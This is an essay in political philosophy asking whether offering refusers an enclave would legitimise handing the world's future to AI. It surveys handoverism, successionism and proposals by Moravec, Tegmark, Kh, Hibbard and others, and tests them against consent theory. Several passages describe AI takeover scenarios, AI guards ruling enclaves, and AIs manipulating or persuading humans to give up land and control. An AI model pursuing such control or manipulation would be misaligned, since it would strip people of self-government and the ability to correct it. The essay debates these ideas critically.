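# Would a right to opt out make handing the world to AI legitimate?

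## The question and the ideas it depends on

In debates about artificial intelligence, a handover is a transfer of the main decisions about the world's future from humans to AI systems. People might plan it or merely accept it as it happens. Some people who work on AI expect a handover and some want one, usually because they think a capable and well-meaning system would run the world better than people do. The obvious objection is that most of humanity hasn't agreed to this. One reply is to give those who refuse an enclave, a territory that stays under human control and might be as small as a district or as large as a solar system. Everyone else would count as having agreed, because they had the chance to leave.

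Whether that reply succeeds is a question for political philosophy, and parts of that question are very old. In Plato's *Crito*, Socrates considers the argument that an Athenian who stayed in the city when he was free to leave with his property has agreed to obey its laws. The new parts are how much people would be agreeing to and the chance that they could never take it back.

### Handing over a task and handing over the future

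By late 2026 the belief that humanity should hand over control was called "handoverism". Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes the future its supporters hope for, in which human beings survive and live comfortably but no longer decide the direction of their civilisation. She writes that concrete accounts are hard to find. In the version she takes the blogger Scott Alexander to favour, people build an AI of godlike ability, satisfy themselves that it is fully aligned (roughly, that it wants what they would wish it to want), and ask it to arrange the world as it sees fit.

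People give AI far smaller amounts of decision-making power all the time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, gives the everyday example of his own session with Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic. The difference between such transfers and handing over the world was at issue in a public dispute in November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should give up some decisions to superintelligent systems, meaning systems far more capable than any person. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said earlier in the year that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, replied within the day that he had never favoured surrendering human free will. According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO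 warns against handing human control over to AI*, he complained that the reporting blurred the difference between an AI that governs society and an AI that completes a particular task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug.

The difference is real, but some cases fall between the two. Mills also cites a 2024 essay in which Amodei imagined one possible economy where AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in humans. Distributing resources is a task, in a sense, but it is also a large part of what governments do.

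In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Goals form a hierarchy in which lower ones serve higher ones, and someone who loses control of lower goals may keep control of higher ones. A passenger in a self-driving car, for example, no longer steers but still picks the destination. On this account, handing the world to AI gives up control near the top of the hierarchy, where people decide what sort of world they want. Chin and colleagues add that whoever is in control must also be able to change goals, since nobody sets them all at the start.

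That requirement also separates lending power from giving it away. In an emergency, the Roman Republic would appoint a dictator with sweeping powers for at most six months, but in 44 BC Julius Caesar became dictator for life. An AI might likewise run the response to a crisis and then return its authority, or it might receive authority that nobody can take back. In March 2026 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo drew a related distinction between letting AIs make the decisions and relying on AIs that could betray people if they chose. The first can happen without the second, because people might leave most decisions to AIs while keeping the means to stop them.

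A promise to return power is not enough to determine which kind of transfer has taken place. Officials who spend twenty years reviewing an AI's proposals may lose the skill to govern without it, even if they remain in office.

A handover could also happen without anyone planning it. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, told a Harvard audience in October 2026 that the AI industry had largely accepted a future in which AI takes increasing control of companies and governing bodies. He published the lecture the next month as *The Silent Consensus* (2026). According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that people in the industry share this expectation because they think the outcome is inevitable, whether or not they think it is good. An employee of a large AI company similarly told Teslo that rule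 by a benevolent AI was not the outcome he preferred, but that he saw no other once superintelligence arrived, and that it was much better than everyone dying.

The companies' leaders say otherwise in public. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement of 30 November 2026, favours limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Mowshowitz doubts that any company has a workable plan for keeping control. The only alternative he knows of that is better than a handover is not building superintelligence. If he is right, a handover could happen even with every leading company publicly opposed to it. The argument from a right to opt out fits best when somebody proposes a handover and other people can turn it down. It fits poorly when a handover happens without anyone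 deciding on it, because there is no point at which people could refuse.

### Successionism

Some people go further than accepting a handover and endorse successionism, the view that AI systems should, or may rightly, take over from humanity, as the ones who steer the future or as the ones whose lives matter in it. The idea predates current AI systems by years. At a birthday party for Elon Musk in 2015, as the physicist Max Tegmark remembers it, the Google co-founder Larry Page argued that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* retells the story.

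In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (May 2026), the journalist Sigal Samuel describes a successionist gathering she attended in September 2025, an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences. Its subject was the "Worthy Successor", an AI so far beyond human beings that they would want it to replace them. The organiser, the AI market researcher Daniel Faggella, asked the audience to think of consciousness as a flame, perhaps the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and of humanity as the torch that carries it. If AI could carry the flame further, and have experiences and kinds of value that people cannot imagine, why should people stand in its way?

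Samuel's companions over drinks afterwards wanted different things. A biologist hoped to merge humans with AI and expected only a select group to make it through the change. A researcher at a major AI company was content for no humans to survive, reasoning that AI systems have learned from human writing, so something of the human spirit would live on in them.

Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the event, along with people from think tanks that shape American AI policy. Samuel concludes that the view is not a fringe one. Her guest list is weaker evidence for that than it seems, because people also go to hear ideas they reject. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, for example, told the audience that he wanted AI to remain a tool. Teslo, who mixes with AI researchers in San Francisco, thinks successionism isn't popular or common. Futurism quotes the computer scientist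 Jaron Lanier as saying that the believers are few but hold positions of great influence, which may be about right.

"Successionism" covers two claims, and a person can hold one without the other. Control successionism is about who decides. In its mild form, it is only the claim that AI might make new institutions possible. For instance, an AI official that nobody can bribe might not need the safeguards that human officials require. In its strong form, it is the claim that humans should not choose the direction of the world, or perhaps even of their own lives, and that AI systems should do so using their own judgment. Experiential successionism is about whose lives give the world its value. Its adherents think that a universe with AI minds but no humans or other organic life could be good, and possibly better than any future with people in it.

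Most handoverists, as Teslo describes them, want humanity to survive and flourish. They lean towards control successionism and don't object to human life itself, so they would give up little by allowing an enclave. An experiential successionist may object to the enclave because it uses land and energy that could support minds he thinks more valuable.

The philosopher Émile Torres (2026) argues in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* that the term obscures a second group, who reject replacement by machines but want to become something no longer human by merging with AI or copying their minds into computers. Some in this group say that unmodified people could live alongside the new kind. Torres finds that totally implausible, because the old species would be useless to its successors and in their way. This is a forecast about the motives of beings who do not yet exist, and others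 may reasonably make a different one. But the distinction between the two groups shows that a person might have two separate things to refuse: being governed by AI, and sharing a world with people who have become something else.

### Refusers, and what it takes to agree

A refuser is a person who does not agree to the handover. There might be a great many. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, calls the idea extremely unpopular with the general public, while repeating Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports it. (Teslo had lived in San Francisco for three weeks when she published her essay, so the percentage deserves some caution.)

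Even a few refusers are a problem for anyone who wants the handover to be voluntary, because decisions about the future of the world affect everybody in it. When one patient refuses an operation, the next can still have it, but AI systems could not make these decisions only for the people who agreed to the handover. A referendum would not remove the problem. Many democrats believe that a fair vote may bind the people who lose it, but it does not turn their refusal into agreement. Teslo says that she cannot see where the consent of most of humanity would come in. Enclave proposals are meant to answer this by moving the refusers somewhere the arrangement would not affect them.

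Consent is an act by which a person permits what would otherwise wrong them, or takes on a duty they did not have. For example, it lets a guest enter a home without trespassing and a surgeon operate without committing assault. Because consent changes people's rights and duties, philosophers and lawyers attach conditions to it. The best-known statement of these conditions comes from medicine. The Nuremberg Code, which American judges set out in 1947 at the trial of Nazi doctors, requires the subject of an experiment to have the legal capacity to consent, to be able to choose freely without force, fraud or duress, and to know and understand enough to make an enlightened decision.

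Political philosophers use much the same conditions. The person must know what they are agreeing to, including the serious risks and the alternatives. They must be competent, which rules out small children and anyone too ill or confused to weigh the choice. They must also be free from coercion. Someone who hands over money because a robber threatens to kill them has not consented, since both options leave them worse off than if the robber had never appeared.

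Consent also requires some sign of agreement, such as a signature, a spoken yes or an act that everyone understands to mean yes. A few philosophers think a private state of mind is enough, but for public purposes other people need evidence of it. Silence can count as a sign if the person knows that they have a choice, knows how to object and by when, and can object without great difficulty or penalty. When a committee chair asks for objections and hears none, the members have consented, except for anyone who slept through the question.

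### Doing good and having the right to rule

One question is whether a handover that would make everyone better off would still need their consent. Mills reports that some who favour the handover think it would be unreasonable, and perhaps wrong, for people to keep control once AI has proved better than them at curing diseases and averting disasters. According to Castro, Amodei took the opposite view in his reply to Mills's article. Amodei compared the question with old arguments about autocracy, and wrote that no gain in efficiency or security would justify a society in giving up "legitimacy or self-determination".

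The American philosopher A. John Simmons's *Justification and Legitimacy* (1999) gives the standard account of what divides these two positions. To justify a state, on his account, is to show that having it is better than having none, or better than the other arrangements people could realistically bring about. This justification depends on the state's general benefits and on whether it does wrong in producing them, rather than on its relationship with any particular person. Legitimacy, in Simmons's sense, is a state's right over a particular person to impose duties on her, to have her obey, and to use force if she does not. Benefits alone, he argues, cannot create that right. It has to come from something that has happened between the state and her, which Simmons, following John Locke, thinks is her consent.

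A business is a smaller example of the same structure. Suppose a company repairs roofs cheaply and well. That is a good reason for the company to exist and for the neighbours to be glad of it, but it does not entitle the company to repair a homeowner's roof without being asked and then bill her.

On Simmons's view, an arrangement can be justified and still lack legitimacy. He believes this is true of most existing states, including some that treat their citizens well. Legitimacy can also vary from person to person, so the same government may have a right to rule one resident but not her neighbour. A handover to AI could therefore bring enormous benefits, rest on the sincere agreement of billions, and still have no authority over someone who refused. Philosophers who do not ground legitimacy in consent would reject that conclusion. For those who accept it, an opt-out is attractive because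 if everyone who refuses can leave, perhaps everyone who remains under the arrangement has agreed to it.

An opt-out rule includes people unless they choose to leave, whereas an opt-in rule excludes them until they agree. The economist Albert Hirschman supplied the usual terms, exit and voice, for how people can respond to an arrangement they dislike. Exit means leaving it, and voice means trying to change it from within through votes, protest or argument.

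## What refusers have been offered

Since at least 1993, writers on AI have described places for people who want no part in a machine future. Most of these descriptions are a few paragraphs in an argument about something else. The writers disagree on almost every term of the offer, including who would have to leave home.

### Who leaves and who stays

The oldest offer sends away the people who embrace the technology and lets everyone else keep the planet. In *The Age of Robots* (1993), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected that by about 2050 robots would do nearly all the work and people would live on taxes from robot-run companies. He did not imagine a handover on Earth, where only humans would vote and the companies' software would contain laws that the companies had no desire to break. He worried about humans who turned themselves into machines, because they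 would have no such laws and might trample the planet by accident or on purpose. If governments outlawed the change, some people would make it in secret, and he foresaw ugly confrontations when others found out.

Moravec proposes a compromise he calls a "radical escape clause". People on Earth may improve their health, strength, intelligence and lifespan within broad human limits. Anyone who wants to go further must give up legal standing as a human being, including the vote, the public income, police protection and the right to live on Earth. In return they get complete freedom in space and a severance payment large enough to set up a comfortable homestead there. Moravec also suggests a softer version, in which voters let an emigrant leave behind a copy that is content to stay on Earth only because its psychology has been altered.

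Kh, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, would move the refusers instead. In the title of Kh's post, *When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world*, "fooming" is the runaway growth of an AI that keeps improving itself, and AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities as broad as a person's. Kh asks anyone who starts such a process to make sure that every person now alive can choose to live in a galaxy where AGI is permanently banned. Those who choose it would wake up on a planet as much like Earth before AGI as possible. Its institutions would work roughly as they do now, even though many of the people who used to run them had stayed behind. The galaxy might be so remote that the expansion of the universe would prevent anyone there from ever seeing what intelligent beings were doing elsewhere, and the settlers might then have to spend a long time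 frozen before they arrived.

Two other proposals leave human beings where they are. *Sanctuary for Humans*, another LessWrong post, would reserve the Earth or the solar system permanently for humans alone. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) suggests a similar division in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, written while a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organisation. Humans would get "unfettered control over the solar system" and a large share of other resources, while AIs that reason carefully about ethics would decide what to do with the rest of the universe.

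That division depends on a guess about what people want. Bentham's Bulldog thinks most people care about what happens around Earth and give little weight to distant galaxies, which would take a very long time to reach anyway, but concedes that this guess could be wrong. Most people might be horrified if the AIs decided that the best use of space was a vast population whose lives were barely worth living, however well things were going around Earth.

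In the "libertarian utopia" scenario in Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017), everyone shares the Earth, which has machine zones full of factories and computers, mixed zones where humans live alongside robots and uploaded minds, and human-only zones. The human-only zones ban both machines with human-level general intelligence and people with technological enhancements. A small fraction of humanity chooses to live there. They live much as people do today, except that poverty is mostly gone and most of today's diseases have cures. Many of them are quite happy, though they understand little of what the minds in the other zones are doing.

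### How the boundary would hold

People in an enclave could hardly defend it against systems far more capable than they are, so the more detailed proposals rely on machines to do so. In Moravec's plan, the robot companies' built-in laws include "police" clauses that make them act together against any company or robot that goes wrong. He suggests extending those clauses to the defence of the planet. But he also expects space to develop faster than Earth, because the beings there face fewer restrictions and fiercer competition, so the defenders would fall steadily further behind the beings they were guarding against. Moravec hopes that former humans will stay decent, partly because a good reputation is very valuable among immortals who trade with one another, but it is less clear why they would need a good reputation on Earth.

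The people who remain might also have less control than their votes suggest. Moravec predicts that companies competing for customers will build detailed models of human psychology and steer people with subtle cues, "like adults redirecting toddlers". He is describing how people will shop, but the same skill would work on voters.

Kh's galaxy needs a different sort of guard, an AGI exempt from the ban on AGI so that it can enforce it. Kh accepts that this system would probably have to stay ahead of the human inhabitants for ever. It would also have to decide whether the ban covers a brain implant, a gradual series of implants that ends up doing most of the thinking, or a copy of a human mind in a computer. Kh would like people to be able to become much more intelligent if they do it slowly and carefully, but doubts that anyone could write the rule down in advance. The guard would therefore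 make decisions about how humanity may develop, which would give an AI a good deal of power in a place meant to be free of AIs.

Tegmark describes a similar guard for the whole world, called the "Gatekeeper", a superintelligence that interferes only as much as it must to stop anyone from building another. He notes that critics could object to the permanent limit on technology, and that such a system would not step in to prevent great suffering or even extinction. Kh likewise accepts that outsiders must do nothing if the people in the free galaxy create a deadly plague, turn fascist or torture on a vast scale.

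Property law sets the boundary of Tegmark's zones. The superintelligent AIs have agreed to a single rule, the protection of private property, including property owned by humans. Early on, groups of humans banded together and forbade the sale of property in their zones to non-humans. Tegmark gives several reasons to think this would not last. The AIs might merge, or the smartest might take over. They would need nothing from humans, so they would have no obvious reason to respect human ownership. The futurist Ray Kurzweil has speculated that AIs would respect humans for having created them. Tegmark replies that people owe their intelligence to their DNA but still use birth control, which keeps that DNA from being passed on.

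Even AIs that respected the law might eventually get the land. They could persuade people to campaign for lifting the ban on sales, and a parent who firmly opposed the AIs might still sell a field to save a sick child. Falling birth rates could also empty the zones within a few thousand years, even if the AIs did nothing.

In another of Tegmark's scenarios, a benevolent AI dictator divides the Earth into sectors, including religious ones and a "traditional" one where people grow their own food without fear of famine. At first people can move between sectors whenever they like, and every child learns that they may leave the one they were born in. People can choose among many ways of life, but no sector is an enclave outside the AI's rule. The AI makes the universal rules, watches everyone and carries out all the punishments. People who wish that humans had more control over their society keep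 quiet, because challenging the AI would be suicidal. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), a summary of the book for the Future of Life Institute, lists a bleaker scenario called "Zookeeper", in which an all-powerful AI keeps a few humans who feel like zoo animals.

### Changing one's mind

Free movement between sectors is unusual. Under Moravec's clause, those who leave Earth give up the right to live there, and he describes their departure as a banishment. Those who stay can change their minds later, but the option gets worse the longer they wait. He expects the beings in space to absorb neighbours who fail to keep up, and thinks this may be the routine fate of humans who "dally too long on slow Earth". Before leaving, some latecomers might negotiate good terms for being absorbed.

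Kh's settlers would have no contact with the rest of the universe, and if their galaxy were as remote as he suggests, a return would be physically impossible. He offers two ways to soften this. The ban might last only 100 or 1,000 years, after which people who had thought about it for longer could let AI into their lives. Or each person could branch into two copies, one that moves and one that stays. Copying would make the choice much less painful, though the copy that moved still couldn't come back.

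His offer and the promise of safety in *Sanctuary for Humans* both go to people alive now, and neither gives descendants a choice of their own. A child born in the free galaxy would live under a decision that a parent made, perhaps thousands of years earlier.

### Opting out without going anywhere

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, describes an opt-out that involves no territory. He proposes an AI that learns what every person values and acts on the results. Assistants with human-level intelligence talk with people, while a separate system observes everyone and builds a model of the world. Hibbard admits the design is "extremely intrusive" and, as a possible remedy, lets people opt out of the surveillance at either of two levels.

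At level 1, a person refuses to deal with an assistant, but the system still observes them and estimates their values. It takes their wishes into account in its decisions, though perhaps less accurately than other people's. At level 2, the system observes the person only by chance, for instance when they speak to someone it is watching, and it leaves their values out of its decisions.

The arithmetic shows how much a person gives up at level 2. For a group of n people, the AI scores each possible outcome as

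U = [f(u₁) + f(u₂) + … + f(uₙ)] / n

where u is the value that each person would assign to the outcome, and f is a function that gives extra weight to improvements for the least satisfied. Suppose, ignoring f for simplicity, that three people live in a valley and the AI is considering a reservoir. Two of them would rate life with the reservoir at 0.6 and life without it at 0.5. The third, whose house would be under water, rates the same outcomes at 0.1 and 0.9. With all three in the sum, the reservoir scores about 0.43 and the untouched valley about 0.63, so the AI leaves the valley alone. If the third person has opted out at level 2, the scores are 0.6 and 0.5, and the AI floods the house.

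The result would change if the two neighbours cared enough about what happened to her to rate the reservoir lower themselves. Hibbard means this when he writes that the only protection for such people would be the compassion of others. The AI would not observe them, but they would still live in the world it runs. He also mentions an opt-in arrangement, in which several AIs serve different groups and people choose which AIs may observe them, but he fears that competition between these AIs would be dangerous.

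### What the offers are for

| Proposal | Who has to move | What refusers keep | Who enforces the boundary | Can one return? | What the author offers it for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | People who transform themselves | Earth, the vote, a public income and police protection | Robot companies, through laws in their software | No way back for those who leave; those who stay can go later | Safety on Earth |
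| Tegmark, human-only zones | People who want to live in such a zone | Land and a richer version of present-day life | AIs that agree to respect property | Perhaps, but the zones ban enhanced people | A scenario for readers to judge |
| Hibbard | Nobody | More privacy; at level 1, also some weight in the AI's decisions | Nobody, as there is no territory | No rule given | Easing concerns about surveillance and manipulation |
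| *Sanctuary for Humans* | No human | The Earth or the solar system | Not specified | No rule given | Less biased decisions about the rest of the universe |
| Bentham's Bulldog | No human | The solar system and a large slice of other resources | In effect, the AIs that control the rest | Left open | Answering the worries that humans would lose their say and that AI's values would be alien |
| Kh | Refusers | A galaxy and a planet like Earth before AGI | An AGI that enforces the ban | No, though a copy could stay behind | A test for self-improving AI, and respect for each living person |

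None of the six claims that offering a way out proves that the people who stay have agreed. Moravec wants to keep dangerous beings off the Earth without driving them into hiding. Tegmark presents his scenarios for readers to rank, without recommending any, and spends as long on the weaknesses of the human-only zones as on their attractions. Hibbard's opt-out lets people refuse to be watched, but not to refuse the AI's power over what happens.

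*Sanctuary for Humans* aims to help people think clearly. The post assumes that humans will probably decide the future of the universe, and that the best future might contain digital minds, or something stranger, in place of biological people. People who expect to die in such a future will find reasons against it, whatever its merits. A guaranteed refuge would remove that fear and let them judge the alternatives more fairly, but only if they trust the guarantee. The people it protects are also the ones who will be deciding, so the refuge doesn't replace taking part in the decision. A sanctuary secures only humanity's survival, which a commenter on the post distinguishes from a higher level of success in which humanity also keeps control of the future.

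Bentham's Bulldog comes closer to addressing consent. The essay's replies to the objection that a handover would disenfranchise humans include leaving them unfettered control of the solar system and suggesting that good decisions may matter more than democratic input. But the solar system is offered to humanity as a whole, and nobody asks individuals whether they accept. A person who objected to AI control of the other galaxies would receive the same share as one who welcomed it. The offer is also hard to reconcile with the essay's idea of handing over power by giving political rights to digital minds until they outnumber human voters. If many of those minds lived in the solar system, either they would have no vote there or humans would not have unfettered control of it.

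Only Kh proposes giving each person a choice and trying to protect that choice from influence. Under its proposal, no AI may manipulate people before they decide, and any manipulation that has already happened should be reversed as far as possible. Ideally, the pre-AGI version of each person would decide. Kh describes this as a natural thing to ask of anyone who is "subjecting everyone to the end of the human era", and proposes that people treat the choice as a right.

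Even so, Kh's main reason for the proposal is that it makes developers think harder. To guarantee the galaxy, an AI would have to do something precise and humane for trillions of years, a much harder test than behaving well in familiar situations or writing good essays on ethics. Kh believes AI would fail it. He expects the option would not survive a runaway process even if its creators tried to preserve it, and he would rather they banned AI and never started. He also wants the commitment to rule out any successionism that leaves no room for existing people. He does not claim that those who turned down the galaxy would have consented to whatever happened in the rest of the universe.

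## The case that a way out settles the matter

Political philosophers have supplied the parts of the argument from consent that the enclave proposals lack, mostly while thinking about kings, communes and migration. Put together, it goes like this:

1. Authority over a person is legitimate only if that person consents to it.
2. People who stay under an arrangement when they could have left it consent to it.
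3. People who leave are not subject to it.

So nobody lives under the arrangement without having consented.

The conclusion follows from the premises, since everybody either stays or leaves. But Premise 1 makes consent only necessary for legitimate authority, not sufficient. If the argument works, it removes the objection that people never agreed to a handover. To show that the AI has a right to rule, the argument's defenders must add the premise that consent is enough, even for something this large. Some philosophers would accept that premise. The American libertarian Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), thought that a free system would let a person sell himself into slavery, though he noted that other writers disagree.

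### Locke on staying and leaving

Premise 1 and the best-known defence of premise 2 come from John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). Locke holds that people are naturally free and that only their own consent can put them under political power. Few ordinary subjects have ever promised to obey their government, so Locke explains their duty to obey by arguing that consent can be tacit. In his view, anyone who owns or uses any part of a government's territory agrees to obey its laws for as long as the use lasts, whether he holds land for ever, rents a room for a week or merely travels on the highway.

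The obligation "begins and ends with the enjoyment". A landowner who has given only this kind of consent may sell his land or give it away, then join another commonwealth or found a new one with others in any part of the world they find empty. This passage contains both claims of the enclave argument, that those who stay have agreed to the government and that those who leave are free of it.

Tacit consent is also weaker than express consent. On Locke's account, someone who expressly agrees to join a commonwealth belongs to it permanently, unless it dissolves or expels him, while someone who has only tacitly consented by staying remains free to leave. So if the offer of an enclave closed after a year, those who had not taken it would be under a permanent AI authority that their tacit consent could not have created.

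Staying doesn't make anyone a member of the society either. Locke says a foreigner who spends his whole life in a country must obey its laws, but only an express promise would make him a member. People who failed to opt out of a handover would be in much the same position, so somebody would have to ask them before they could become full members of the new order.

### Communities that anyone may leave

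Locke treats leaving as a right that subjects keep, and Nozick makes it the test of a good society. Nozick asks readers to imagine the world they would most like to live in, including its inhabitants, who can each imagine a world of their own and move there. People would leave many of these worlds for better ones. A world is stable if no one in it can think of another lasting world they would rather live in. Nozick calls a world that anyone may leave an "association". He calls one that some of its inhabitants may not leave an "east-berlin", after East Berlin, whose communist rulers had built a wall to stop people from leaving.

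In this model, the freedom to leave rules out one sort of exploitation without any law against it. Suppose a man imagines a world where he is absolute monarch and nine other people toil for him. The nine would be better off in the same world without him, so they imagine that world and move there. More generally, an association can't be stable if some group of its members would all do better in an association of their own.

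Real people can't imagine their neighbours into existence. The nearest equivalent is what Nozick calls the framework, a wide range of communities that people may found, leave, and join if the members admit them. He equates it with a minimal state, which protects people's rights and does little else. The communities inside it can be as strict as they like, but nobody may impose a utopia on other people. A commune may insist on equal sharing and refuse all exemptions, although a national government would have no right to impose the same rule on a whole country. A town that let an AI make all its decisions would presumably be acceptable too.

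One of Nozick's reasons is that people differ too much for a single society to suit them all. He lists Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Yogi Berra, the Buddha and several dozen others, and asks whether one kind of life is best for each of them. He also argues that even if one society were best for everyone, nobody knows enough to design it, so it is better to let people try many kinds and leave the ones they find defective. This supports a handover up to a point, since cautious people could see how life under AI turned out before they joined. But the trials are useful because people can abandon what fails and go back to something they had earlier rejected, which they could not do after an irreversible handover.

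Nozick sorts utopians by how they treat people who disagree. An imperialistic utopian would force everyone into one pattern of life, while a missionary utopian hopes to persuade everyone to adopt it. An existential utopian only wants the pattern to exist somewhere, for those who choose it. A supporter of the handover who sincerely offers enclaves is a missionary or an existential utopian. Anyone who wanted to put the whole world under AI would be an imperialistic one, and perhaps so would anyone who wanted to forbid everyone else to live under it.

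But Nozick asks more of a nation than most enclave proposals would give. He thinks a nation should let people opt out of its requirements without moving away. A small community need not, because its members meet dissenters face to face and may own the land together. A world run by AI would be much more like a nation than a small community. He also thinks "don't join" is a more forceful reply to a critic than "leave", because someone who has put down roots finds it hard to go. He remarks that the existence of America never made the practices of Tsarist Russia legitimate. He also considers compensating people whose community changes around them.

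The political theorist Chandran Kukathas sets a lower standard. In *The liberal archipelago*, Kukathas (2003) makes freedom of association the fundamental principle of a free society. Norton (2021) explains in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* that, in Kukathas's metaphor, society is the sea and associations are islands that make and enforce their own rules. Members who won't comply leave, or the others exclude them. Kukathas applies this view to the state too, since he regards political society as one more association, which rests on its members' willingness to keep associating.

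The hard cases are groups that treat some of their members badly. The Mises Review's *The Inviolable Conscience* (2005) gives the example of a religious group that keeps women at home. Kukathas would not let the state intervene so long as the women may leave. The philosopher Will Kymlicka objects that women who have never learned of any other life may not be making choices of their own. Kukathas answers that people are free to reject the ideal of an examined, self-chosen life, and that the state would violate their consciences by forcing it on them. He admits that leaving can be extremely costly but insists, in a sentence the Mises Review quotes, that "[t]he magnitude of the cost does not affect the freedom."

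This standard is very easy for a defender of enclaves to meet. A refuser would lose nearly everything she knew by moving to another galaxy, but under this test she would be free as long as nobody stopped her. Kukathas also doesn't need premise 2. He claims only that people who may leave have kept their liberty, so he doesn't have to show that the women approve of their group's rules, or even that they have agreed to them. Anyone who prefers this version of the argument must weaken premise 1 so that authority requires only the freedom to leave.

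### A ballot and a move

Ilya Somin, a law professor at George Mason University, argues that people often gain more political freedom by leaving than by voting, which is how most democrats would naturally settle a question like the handover. In *Foot Voting, Federalism, and Political Freedom* (2014), he puts the chance that one ballot decides an American presidential election at roughly 1 in 60 million. Nobody would say that a woman had freedom of religion if she had that chance of deciding which religion to practise, and a worker with the same chance of deciding whether to quit his job would be a serf. Somin asks why political freedom should be different.

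By contrast, a person who moves nearly always changes the government she lives under. Even in a family of ten who decide together, her voice counts for far more than it would in an election. Somin adds that this gives people a reason to learn about their options, while voters have little reason to. In a 2006 poll, only 42 percent of Americans could name the three branches of their federal government. Yet in the early twentieth century, millions of black Southerners learned enough about conditions in the North to move there, although most had little schooling and southern governments often tried to keep them ignorant.

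Somin credits voting with making leaders avoid obvious disasters, and points out that no modern democracy has had a mass famine on its own territory. But he thinks voting falls well short of consent. Speaking to the legal scholar Jack Balkin (2020) in *Free to move interview with Ilya Somin*, he compares government to a doctor whose patients can't refuse treatment and know too little to judge the doctor's skill.

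Moving would have an even greater advantage over voting in the case of a handover. In a world referendum with billions of voters, one person's chance of deciding the result would be far smaller than 1 in 60 million. If there were an enclave, she could be almost certain of living under human government by moving there. She would also be choosing the basic structure of her political system, which ordinary voters seldom get to do.

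But Somin concedes that people who vote with their feet generally don't decide how many jurisdictions there are or where the boundaries run. This is a minor limitation in his own field, because Americans can choose among fifty states and thousands of towns. Someone who refused AI rule might have only one enclave to choose, on terms set by the people she was trying to get away from.

### The argument from veto

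A way out also helps the people who want the handover. If legitimacy required everyone's agreement and refusers had nowhere to go, any one of them could stop the change for everyone else. Locke saw the same problem in ordinary politics. He writes in the *Second Treatise* that getting every person's consent to each decision is "next to impossible", because some people will be ill or busy and the rest will disagree. He argues that a society that required such consent would break up almost as soon as it formed.

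Locke's solution is majority rule, but only within a society that each member has agreed to join. Humanity has never formed such a society. On his principles, then, a majority of the world's people has no right to bind the rest, whichever way the vote goes.

Suppose eight billion people vote and 60 percent want a handover. Under majority rule, AI would govern 3.2 billion people against their will. If the vote had to be unanimous, 4.8 billion would have to give up the future they wanted, even if only one person had voted against it. If the two sides can separate, each gets what it asked for, at least in its own territory. This is the best reason to think that an enclave respects people on both sides better than a vote would.

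In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, the blogger Andy Masley describes what can go wrong when a majority decides everything. His example is a town that is 80 percent Catholic and 10 percent Muslim, where the Muslims want to buy land for a mosque. If the town votes on whatever anyone builds, the mosque will probably lose. Masley calls this "homogenizing" democracy, because the majority imposes its idea of a good life on everyone else. He prefers a "pluralist" kind, which gives people with very different beliefs some control over how they are governed without letting any group dominate the others. He worries that some opponents of AI talk about democracy when they want to stop other people from using AI.

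Masley is writing about chatbots and data centres and sets aside the case of a handover, though it is easy to extend his example to one by putting people who want to live under AI in the place of the Muslims. He makes an exception for dangers that everyone shares. He thinks people should have democratic control over whether their neighbours get nuclear weapons, and over AI that might lead to weapons of similar power. He has no interest in what the Taliban think a company's chatbot should value, but says he will come back to them if AI ever runs all of society.

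The exception points to a weakness in the argument from veto. Suppose ten of the eleven households in a building want a new heating system. If the pipes can bypass the eleventh flat, its owner has no good reason to forbid the others to install them. If the pipes have to run through her bedroom, her refusal stops the whole scheme, but she has only kept control of her own bedroom, and it would be odd to accuse her of ruling the other ten households. Locke makes a similar assumption when he says that any number of people may unite under a government because this leaves everyone else as free as before. So the argument from veto depends on premise 3, that those who leave are not subject to the new order. If the handover would reach refusers wherever they went, they would be in the same position as the owner whose bedroom is in the way.

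Separation can be kinder to refusers than an enclave. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Secession*, "plebiscitary" theorists believe that a majority in part of a country may break away and take the territory with them, even if nobody has treated them unjustly, provided they can run a working government. By that rule, if most people in Portugal refused the handover, they could keep Portugal. Refusers scattered among supporters would still have to move. Other theorists allow secession only as a remedy for serious injustice, so their answer would depend on whether the handover was one.

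The right to separate might bring the veto back in another form. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that a minority with a constitutional right to secede can threaten to use it whenever a vote goes against them. The philosopher Allen Buchanan replies that a constitution can require large majorities and a waiting period before anyone secedes, as Ethiopia's does. Sunstein's worry may not matter much for a handover, because a threat to leave works only on those who would lose something by the departure, and an economy run by AI might not need the people who left. But it might not need those who stayed either, and they would then lack the protection the other nine had from Nozick's imaginary monarch, who could not exploit them because he needed them.

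### What each premise needs

Premise 1, that authority requires consent, holds only on the theory of legitimacy that Simmons shares with Locke. On other theories an opt-out may be unnecessary. The premise also holds only if each person can grant the authority on their own behalf. People can plainly grant an AI authority over how their own town will run, but it is less clear that anyone can authorise it to decide what happens to people who haven't been born.

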